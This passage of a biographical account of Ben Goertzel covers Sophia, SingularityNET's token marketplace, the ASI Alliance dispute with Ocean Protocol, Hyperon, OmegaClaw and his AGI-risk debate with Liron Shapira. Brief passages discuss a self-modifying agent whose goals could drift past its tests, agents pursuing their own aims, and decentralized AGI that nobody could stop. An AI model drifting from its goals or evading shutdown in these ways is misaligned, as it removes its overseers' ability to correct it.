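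OpenCog had a small part. At the 2016 AGI conference, it ran a conversation using language models trained on Dick's novels and used PLN to let another Hanson robot, Han, draw simple logical conclusions. Goertzel called the logic in Han's demonstration trivial. His team needed years of effort before it could use OpenCog as a stable, real-time controller, in 2018. One of the first uses was running Sophia as a meditation guide in a study at a Californian university, which Goertzel conceded wasn't sophisticated either.

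Goertzel told Fridman that the job itself had moved the work away from AGI. For research, he would have built a robot toddler that learned words for the things it could see. Sophia instead had to chat about sports, the weather or whichever conference it was attending, with no experience of any of them, so the team needed prepared text.

### The argument over Sophia

Saudi Arabia announced in October 2017 that it had made Sophia a citizen. Joanna Bryson, who studies the ethics of AI, called this "obviously bullshit" and asked how it would affect people to think "you can have a citizen that you can buy". Kriti Sharma argued in Fortune (2017) that sensational robots frighten the public and distract from useful AI.

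Goertzel answered such criticism that November in The Verge's *Sophia the robot's co-creator says the bot may not be true AI* (2017). He agreed that Sophia was not an AGI and said it was "not ideal" that some people thought it was. But he expected AGI within five to ten years, so he thought it was a smaller error to believe it already existed than to believe it would never come. He said people got nothing from his explanations of probabilistic logic, but a smiling robot face made them feel that AGI might be near. He also thought the benefits of worldwide publicity to a startup were obvious. He saw Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to Sophia as a sign that the country wanted to become more progressive.

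In January 2018 Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, made the best-known attack on Sophia. He wrote on Twitter that Sophia was to AI as conjuring is to real magic, and called it "Potemkin AI" and "complete bullsh*t". Goertzel replied in Ghosh's *Facebook's AI boss described Sophia the robot as 'complete b------t'*. He said that neither Facebook nor Google had human-level AI, and that LeCun was treating his own kind of narrow AI as real and Sophia's as fake. He added that a company whose machine learning spread Russian propaganda had no business attacking a startup for making a lovable robot. After Sophia's social media account responded as though the robot had been hurt, LeCun wrote that the robot had no feelings, no opinions and "zero understanding of what it says", as The Daily Dot reported.

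Goertzel and LeCun hardly disagreed about Sophia's abilities, but they did disagree about whether Hanson Robotics was misleading people, and LeCun had the better case. Goertzel had told Quartz that Sophia did not understand everything it was saying and that its dialogue system most resembled Siri, Apple's voice assistant. But when Jimmy Fallon asked on *The Tonight Show* in 2017 whether the robot was basically alive, Hanson answered, "Oh yeah, she is basically alive." Goertzel did publish a clear account of Sophia's three control systems, but only that fall, after the citizenship announcement and about a year and a half after the robot's debut.

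Riccio quotes Hanson as saying that Sophia was both real and "a work of aspirational fiction", and that a Sophia limited to "the reality of robots today" could not "deliver the truth". Hanson Robotics similarly describes Sophia on its website as in some ways a science fiction character and in other ways real science. Hanson also told Goertzel that explaining how the robot worked would change nothing, because people want the illusion.

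Goertzel came to agree, partly because of an earlier experiment in Texas. Visitors talked with a robot modeled on Dick while a friend of Goertzel's typed its replies in another room. When the team showed them the man at the keyboard, some still insisted that they had talked to Dick. The evidence is anecdotal, and it counts against the company as much as for it, because people who ignore explanations are also easy to mislead. Goertzel admitted to Fridman that he would have been annoyed too if he were an outsider, because investors who think AGI already exists have less reason to pay for building it.

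### Humanity+ and the popular books

For years before Sophia, Goertzel had been trying to persuade the public that AGI was near, largely through Humanity+, a nonprofit that began in 1998 as the World Transhumanist Association. It promotes the ethical use of technology to extend human abilities and healthy lifespans, mostly through conferences, courses and publications.

Goertzel has been chairman of Humanity+ at least twice. In January 2010 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank that listed him among its own members, announced that he would chair the Humanity+ board that year (IEET, 2010). By mid-2011 he was vice chairman under Natasha Vita-More, and he still held that post in April 2012, according to IEET (2012). Vita-More's CV lists her as chair from 2011 to 2018 and then as executive director, so Goertzel probably returned as chairman in 2018.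 A 2019 Milken Institute biography and his own 2021 CV both list him as chairman. It is less clear whether he still holds the post. Humanity+'s *Changes at Humanity Plus and Our Future Path*, from December 2024, introduced Edward Hudgins as the new executive director but did not name a chair.

The organization's press published most of his books for general readers. They include *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try* (2014), the interview collection *Between Ape and Artilect* (2014), *The End of the Beginning* (2015), which he edited with his father, and *The AGI Revolution* (2016). He was an officer of the organization for much of this period, so these books received less independent scrutiny than the technical books he published with academic presses. In 2014 he co-edited *The Evidence for Psi*, a collection of research reports on telepathy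 and other claimed psychic abilities, for a different publisher.

### How SingularityNET works

Goertzel and Hanson had long discussed connecting many copies of Sophia to a single AI spread across the internet. In 2017 they founded SingularityNET with the entrepreneur Simone Giacomelli, and Goertzel became chief executive. The project revived his plan from the 1990s, but its first product, a marketplace where programs could buy and sell AI services, was more modest.

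Suppose a developer has written a program that translates Portuguese into English and runs it on their own server or a rented one. The developer lists the program in a registry on the blockchain. The entry leads buyers to a description, a price and an internet address. No company has to approve the listing.

A buyer first deposits SingularityNET's tokens in an escrow, a program on the blockchain that holds money until certain conditions are met. The buyer then sets aside some of the deposit for this developer, with an expiry date. Each request for a translation comes with a digitally signed promise to pay the total owed so far, and software on the developer's side checks the signature before passing the text to the translator. The developer can present the latest promise to the escrow whenever they like and collect the whole sum. Because the blockchain records only the deposit and the occasional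 collection, there are fewer transaction fees. If the developer never collects, the buyer can take the money back after the expiry date.

The buyer can also be a program. A service that summarizes foreign news could hire the translator, pay it from its own deposit and charge its customer for the combined result. Goertzel hoped that such a network would show the synergy he had wanted from OpenCog and become more capable than any of its members. But OpenCog's processes share one memory, while services in the marketplace exchange only requests and answers. The escrow ensures payment but doesn't check quality, so the buyer pays the same for a bad translation as for a good one.

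### The token sale, Cardano and the spin-offs

SingularityNET raised $36 million in December 2017 by selling its token, then called AGI. According to the press release that FinSMEs (2017) published, the sale took 60 seconds, but a company email reproduced in *Singularity TGE Sells Out In 66 secs* describes a longer sale. On December 21 the company opened a 24-hour sale in which each buyer could spend at most 5 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. It removed the limit the next day, and the remaining tokens sold in 66 seconds. More than 4,000 people took part, so the average purchase was at most about $9,000. Would-be buyers had registered for more than $360 million in tokens.

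Goertzel had raised more in two days than Webmind had in its whole existence, and the buyers received tokens instead of company shares. He wrote in *SingularityNET’s Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI* that he had "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions". But the sale is weak evidence of demand for AI services, because it took place at the height of a cryptocurrency boom, when many people bought new tokens hoping to resell them.

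The marketplace ran on Ethereum, whose fees could exceed the price of a small AI task. SingularityNET therefore decided to extend its system to Cardano, a rival blockchain. In 2021 it replaced the original token with a new version, AGIX, and from 2022 holders could move AGIX between the two blockchains.

SingularityNET also started several related projects, most of them with Goertzel as chief scientist. Rejuve collects health data for research on aging and gives tokens to the people who supply it. NuNet was meant to let owners of idle computers rent them out. SingularityDAO used machine learning to manage collections of cryptocurrencies and helped other projects sell tokens. Cardoza (2021) reported in *SingularityDAO debut project on Launchpad, NuNet, closes 2m USD sale* that its first such sale, in November 2021, raised $2 million for NuNet in under 90 seconds. Buyers who already held SingularityNET's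 or SingularityDAO's tokens could take part at the price that venture capital firms had paid.

There is much less evidence that customers used the marketplace itself. The best measure would be how much developers earned from buyers outside SingularityNET and its spin-offs, but there seems to be no reliable public figure for this. Soon after the 2017 token sale, Crowdfund Insider's *SingularityNet Partners With Singapore Fintech NR Capital* reported an agreement to develop AI for commodity trading, but the agreement alone doesn't show that NR Capital became a paying customer. Goertzel wrote in 2018 that even his own work integrating OpenCog with the robot Sophia did not yet involve SingularityNET extensively.

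### The case for decentralized AI

Goertzel thought a few large technology companies were absorbing the world's AI talent and using it badly. His reply to LeCun drew on this view, and he told Fridman that Facebook was programming people "toward vapid consumerism and political extremism". He thought an open market would let small developers earn money without joining such a company. If AGI grew out of the network, no single company or government would own it, and it would have learned from many people with different needs.

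There are good reasons to doubt that a token marketplace could bring this about. Developers could already sell AI services online for ordinary money, whereas a token's price can swing widely between when a customer buys it and when they spend it. Large neural networks also need thousands of chips with very fast connections between them. This favors rich companies, and a marketplace for finished services does not remove that advantage.

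SingularityNET was also less decentralized than it was designed to be. In his CV, Goertzel describes his job there as "general management of all aspects of project operation", which is an ordinary chief executive's role.

Safety is a harder problem for Goertzel. His 2010 plan left room for humanity to pause, but if an AGI ran on thousands of machines with no central owner, there might be nobody able to carry out the pause. Goertzel would answer that this also makes it harder for a dictator or a corporation to seize the AGI. That is an advantage if the AGI is already benevolent, but the same design would make one that isn't harder to stop.

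## The ASI Alliance, Hyperon and OpenBGI, 2024 to 2026

### Three tokens become one

On March 27, 2024, SingularityNET announced that it would merge its token with those of two other blockchain projects: Fetch.ai, which makes software agents that act for their owners, and Ocean Protocol, which runs a market for data. The three called themselves the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (ASI Alliance), with Goertzel as chief executive and Humayun Sheikh, the head of Fetch.ai, as chairman. According to ASI Alliance's *Leadership and Governance*, the organizations stayed separate and a shared council guided the token's economy, so Goertzel's new title did not put him in charge of Fetch.ai or Ocean Protocol.

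Holders of Fetch.ai's and SingularityNET's tokens had approved the plan by mid-April. Fetch.ai's *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024) set out the official rates. Each FET, Fetch.ai's token, would become one ASI, each OCEAN would become 0.433226 ASI, and each AGIX, SingularityNET's token, would become 0.433350 ASI. AGIX holders lost nothing if one FET was then worth about 2.3 AGIX. In practice, the alliance kept FET and planned to rename it instead of creating a new token, and people still often call it FET.

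Fetch.ai announced an expected value of $7.5 billion for the merged tokens. In June 2026 Shapira gave their market value as $541 million, about 7% of that. The comparison is rough because the first figure may include tokens not yet in circulation, but anyone who held the tokens for those two years probably lost most of their money. Goertzel joked in the same conversation that "building a token called ASI is easier than building the actual ASI".

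A fourth member, the cloud-computing company CUDOS, joined in September 2024, according to BitcoinHaber.

### Ocean Protocol leaves

Ocean Protocol's foundation resigned from the alliance and withdrew its directors on October 9, 2025. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reported that the foundation wanted independent control over its token's economics. Forkast reported that Ocean blamed pressure from Fetch.ai.

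The two sides were already fighting over tokens that Ocean had set aside for its community. In July 2025 the holders of about 661 million OCEAN converted them at the official rate into about 286 million FET. CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures* describes the class action that Fetch.ai and three token holders filed in a New York federal court on November 4. They allege that Ocean promised to keep those tokens as rewards for contributors, but moved them to Ocean Expeditions, a Cayman Islands company, and sold about 263 million of the resulting FET. That would be more than a tenth of all FET in circulation, and the plaintiffs say the sales lowered its price.

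Ocean's foundation denies the claims, saying that it does not control OceanDAO, the token holders' collective that owned the tokens, and that the collective set up Ocean Expeditions itself. Its lawyer, Preston Byrne, told CryptoSlate that the case seemed "designed for consumption on social media". But Ocean's founder, Bruce Pon, is the sole director of Ocean Expeditions, so the separation is less clear than the foundation suggests. The sums are also in dispute. Ocean put the money raised at about $22.4 million, while Bubblemaps, which traces blockchain transactions, counted more than $100 million of FET sold, a gap too large for the two figures to describe the same sales.

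The alliance argued its side in an open note, *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*. Its best evidence is a plan that all three founding members agreed to in April 2024, under which about 700 million OCEAN were for community incentives and would keep that purpose after the merger. The plan supports the plaintiffs on what the tokens were for, but it is weaker evidence on who had the right to sell them. The alliance asked who had chosen the people holding the keys to Ocean's wallets, and whether any vote had authorized the sales. Those are good questions, but the partners should have settled them before merging the tokens.

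In February 2026, Ocean's co-founders and an associated organization asked the court to dismiss the case, the latest step reported by Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* (2025). They argued that a Manhattan court has no jurisdiction over defendants in Romania and Germany or over a decentralized organization. A ruling on jurisdiction would not decide who was entitled to the tokens. SingularityNET was not one of the plaintiffs. Goertzel said Ocean's conduct had "very unpleasantly surprised" him and that he would leave the legal questions to the lawyers.

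ASI Alliance's *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* lists the remaining members as Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS. The alliance's announcements name Goertzel as chief executive, and its team page names Sheikh as chairman. Its governance page is out of date, since it still lists Ocean's representatives.

### Hyperon and ASI:Chain

The alliance's main technical project is Hyperon, the rebuilt version of OpenCog. OpenCog's programmers wrote much of its reasoning code in ordinary programming languages, outside the Atomspace, where the system could not easily examine it. Hyperon has its own language, MeTTa, whose programs are stored in the Atomspace alongside the facts they work on.

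The Atomspace might record that Rosa is Tom's parent and that Tom is the parent of Lily and Max, and a MeTTa rule might define a person's grandchildren as the children of their children. When asked for Rosa's grandchildren, the program searches for statements that name her as a parent, finds Tom, then repeats the search for him and returns Lily and Max. The rule is stored as data, so another program can find it, reason about it and rewrite it. This makes MeTTa well suited to an AI that is meant to improve its own code.

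Hyperon also has a faster Atomspace. In DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, Goertzel said that a component called MORK speeds up the memory and lets many processes use it at once, while another, DAS, spreads it across clusters of machines. Programs on different computers could then read one another's half-finished work. Services in SingularityNET's marketplace can't do this, so the ability would bring the network closer to the cognitive synergy that Goertzel wanted from OpenCog.

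PRIMUS, the design for a mind that Goertzel wants to run on Hyperon, updates the one in *Engineering General Intelligence*. It still combines probabilistic reasoning, evolutionary learning and the attention economy, but gives neural networks a larger role. In June 2026 he told Shapira that the team had spent three years on infrastructure that "now basically works" and was moving about two decades of prototypes onto it. So the central question about OpenCog, whether synergy between these methods would appear in practice, was still open.

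The first public release, Hyperon Alpha 1, came out at a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2025. It contained the faster Atomspace, MeTTa and a way for programmers to start in Python, a more familiar language. According to ASI Alliance, it was fast at sparse tasks that depend on finding patterns, while support for "denser workloads" was still to come. Neural networks, the kind of AI that had made the most progress, use mostly dense arithmetic, so the alpha was not yet well suited to them. The alliance's label, alpha, seems more accurate than the DL News interviewer's description of the MeTTa engine as "production-ready".

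The alliance released a test version of its own blockchain, ASI:Chain, at the same event. ASI:Chain is meant to add many blocks of transactions in parallel, rather than one at a time like an ordinary blockchain. It is also meant to divide the network into parts that can each use their own method of agreeing on the record. Users will write contracts in MeTTa, and these contracts could search a body of knowledge and compare several options before committing to one. In the test version, developers could open accounts, move test money and try out applications. In June 2026 Goertzel expected the main network to launch around the end of the year.

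He also had a plan to make the token useful. A customer might pay $500 a month, in dollars, for an AI that helps with research or business strategy. The system would convert the money into tokens, which the AI would spend on other agents. These steady purchases would raise the token's price only if the people receiving the tokens did not sell them immediately. The plan also depends on having a product worth $500 a month.

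### OmegaClaw and predictive coding

OmegaClaw came closest to such a product. Goertzel had admired OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs a language model in a loop and lets it use the internet and other software, but he thought its code was "a horrible mess". Patrick Hammer, a researcher at SingularityNET, wrote a version in about 200 lines of MeTTa. OmegaClaw still relies on a language model for much of what it does. The Atomspace stores what the agent did, why it did it, what users told it and how it has changed its own code.

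A user can suggest an improvement to OmegaClaw's memory or reasoning, and it will rewrite the relevant code during the conversation. It sometimes misunderstood the request or changed itself so badly that it stopped working, so the team had the agent test each change on a copy of itself first. This should catch changes that break the program, but it is much less likely to catch a change that works well while gradually shifting the agent's goals.

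Goertzel told Shapira that more capability came out of OmegaClaw than he thought he had put in, which had not happened to him before in AGI research. He said he was judging by how it felt to use. He conceded that the improvement didn't necessarily show up on benchmarks, but said that ChatGPT wasn't the best on any benchmark when it appeared either. The comparison is weak, since millions of people could soon try ChatGPT for themselves. Goertzel planned a version of OmegaClaw for developers within weeks, then a version ready for companies and a goal system built around compassion by the end of the summer. In the fall, he expected to study what happens when an agent grows more capable but starts to pursue its own aims.

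Goertzel thought that human-level AGI would probably require changing the language model too. Companies train a model and then freeze its weights, partly because further training on new material can make it forget what it knew. He blames many of these limits on backpropagation, the standard training method, which compares a network's output with the right answer and passes the error backward through every layer to calculate how to change each weight. His open-source project FabricPC provides tools for an alternative called predictive coding.

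In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and the network learns from the errors in those predictions. Take a tiny network that multiplies an input of 1 by one weight to get a hidden value, then multiplies that by a second weight to get the output. Both weights start at 1, so the output is 1, but the right answer is 3. The method fixes the output at 3 and looks for the hidden value h that makes the total error as small as possible:

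E = ½(h − 1)² + ½(3 − h)²

The answer is h = 2, which leaves an error of 1 at each step. Each weight then changes in proportion to its own error times its input, which is 1 for the first weight and 2 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 1.1 and 1.2, and the output rises from 1 to 1.32. Each update uses only information from the weight's immediate neighbors.

Goertzel hopes that such local changes will let a model keep learning while people use it. He proposed keeping the first stage of a language model's training as it is and using predictive coding for the later stage, in which the model learns from rewards. OmegaClaw's experiences could then change its language model as well as its symbolic memory. He acknowledged that nobody had yet scaled the method up. It also takes extra computation to find the best hidden values for every example, and even with a local rule,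 new lessons may overwrite old ones because the same weights store both.

### OpenBGI

In the same conversation with Shapira, Goertzel described a new organization, OpenBGI (Open Beneficial General Intelligence). It would develop Hyperon and predictive coding, sell applications to businesses and probably become the biggest user of SingularityNET's network. He was starting it because the work needed far more computing power and more people than SingularityNET could provide.

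OpenBGI would consist of a company and a nonprofit, each with its own money and staff. Goertzel said OpenAI should have been set up this way. His team was still drafting agreements to stop the company from pushing the nonprofit aside once they had built AGI. Those agreements matter more than the two-part structure, because OpenAI also had a nonprofit and a company. Once AGI exists, investors who paid for the work will want control, and the nonprofit will need to be able to refuse them.

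Goertzel did not expect to raise as much money as OpenAI or Anthropic. He hoped to beat them with open code improved by volunteers, an approach that had worked for the free operating system Linux, and with computing power from the processors in people's phones and laptops.

### The debate with Liron Shapira

Goertzel still expected human-level AGI around 2029, the date Ray Kurzweil had forecast in 2005, although he thought it could arrive as early as 2027 or as late as 2032. When Shapira brought up Goertzel's old ten-year forecast, Goertzel replied that it had depended on humanity really trying, which it had not done until ChatGPT. He thought a human-level AGI could make its own software ten or a hundred times more efficient, and become significantly smarter than people within six to twelve months. He thought it might take that long only because a sensible AGI would be cautious about altering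 its own mind.

Shapira asked Goertzel for his "P(doom)", the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. Goertzel said nobody had a rational way to estimate it and offered "π percent", because pi is a nice number. He also declined to say whether the chance of any kind of catastrophe by 2100 was at least 10%. But 0.0001% felt too low to him, given nuclear weapons and the people who control them. He said a number wouldn't change what he did.

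Shapira argued that whether to try a risky AGI depends on how likely civilization is to destroy itself without one. An 80% chance might make it worth trying, while a 10% chance would give people good reason to go slowly. Goertzel did not really answer this. He believes that the right kind of AGI would lower the overall risk, but he can't conclude that without at least roughly comparing the danger of building AGI with the danger of going without it.

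Goertzel said that if he had a dial that could double the speed of everyone's AI research, he would turn it up. He expected to reach AGI before the big companies and the Chinese government either way, so faster research would just get him there sooner. That prediction is hard to believe, because his team's most promising agent ran on a standard language model. He added that acceleration is good only if people build the right kind of AGI, and he preferred decentralized AGI.

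He worried most about the period between the first human-level AGI and superintelligence, when people would try to use the new machines for their own ends. He would rather many groups had their own AGIs than have Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin each control one. Shapira found it hard to imagine a stable balance emerging if everyone had superhuman power. Goertzel answered that superintelligences could share thoughts directly and form a "mindplex", something between a mind and a society, because cooperation solves more problems than conflict. But this answer applies mainly to the period after superintelligence, which worried him less.

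They also argued about the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a mind can combine any level of intelligence with any goals. Goertzel called it "very dishonest and misleading", though he thought it was probably true in principle. In his view, what matters is which minds people are likely to build, and people can raise an AI to be kind, much as they raise children. Shapira objected that much of a child's compassion may be built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion is built in, and said designers would have to build it into an AI as well. This is a large concession, because children are born with that capacity and nobody has yet shown how to give it to a machine.

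Shapira then argued that AIs will keep getting better at achieving goals, and that because everyone lives on "the same game board", one agent's success can mean another's defeat. Goertzel thought this was a childish way to see the universe. He said he could beat his five-year-old daughter and her friends at all their playground games, but that this hardly sums up his life. The example supports Shapira's argument at least as much, since the children are safe because Goertzel cares about them. The outcome still depends on whether a superintelligence would care about people.

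In 2010, Goertzel doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. He spent much of 2025 working on the mathematics of whether an AI that rewrites itself will keep its goals. He convinced himself that a well-designed, compassionate superintelligence would probably stay compassionate, since it would have enough computing power to simulate the effects of a change before making it. He acknowledged that he could not prove this for a system that had barely reached human level, and that he could not convince himself that an AGI with nasty values would become kind as it grew smarter.

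Shapira worried that the first unstable versions might settle permanently on goals that are terrible for people. Goertzel's position supports this worry, because his proof fails in the period he considers most dangerous. To make progress, he suggested building a formal model of the human world precise enough for proofs about AI systems acting in it, and complained that nobody was funding such work. Doubling the speed of AI research would leave less time for this work.

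### Amodei's call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, published an essay asking the leading AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed it. Goertzel (2026) responded two days later in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. He agreed that the risks were real and that companies were not being careful enough, but he thought sincere worry had become mixed with self-interest and elitism.

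He explained this by arguing that evolution gave people both selfish and group-minded motives, which more or less agreed in small bands but conflict in large societies. To avoid the pain of that conflict, people tell themselves flattering stories about why they act as they do. He combined this with David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's theory of open-ended intelligence, which he had explored in his 2024 book *The Consciousness Explosion*. In this theory, a mind balances a drive to preserve itself against a drive to become something new. He argued that evil results when either drive gets out of control, and that any person, company or country can fall into it. He wrote that grandiosity had happened to him "more than once".

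Even if Goertzel is right about Amodei's motives, a slowdown might still make people safer, because a company can benefit from a good policy. His theory also applies to his own case for acceleration, since he sells tokens and was raising money for a rival project.

### Claims that AGI had arrived

That month, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society, which Goertzel leads, examined the evidence in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It noted that neither man had given a definition or a test, and that researchers have never agreed on one. The tests it reviewed include one that Goertzel proposed years ago, in which a robot has to earn a university degree.

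On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with no instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. It also needed fewer actions than a typical person on 96% of the levels. The test's creators warn that even a perfect score doesn't prove AGI. The gap between the two scores partly supports Goertzel's view that memory is a weak point of language models, but OpenAI's model reached the higher score without an Atomspace.

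Another of his criticisms looks weaker. In June he told Shapira that language models are "derivative" and only recombine what people feed into them. The AGI Society reported that in September OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that an internal model more capable than Astra generated the proof, and that the company then used Astra to formalize and verify it.

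Goertzel could reply that he was describing language models on their own, and that mathematical systems pair them with software that checks proofs. But a checker only accepts or rejects arguments, so the ideas in OpenAI's proposed proof had to come from elsewhere in the system. "Derivative" would be a poor description of a model that found a proof mathematicians had failed to find for decades.
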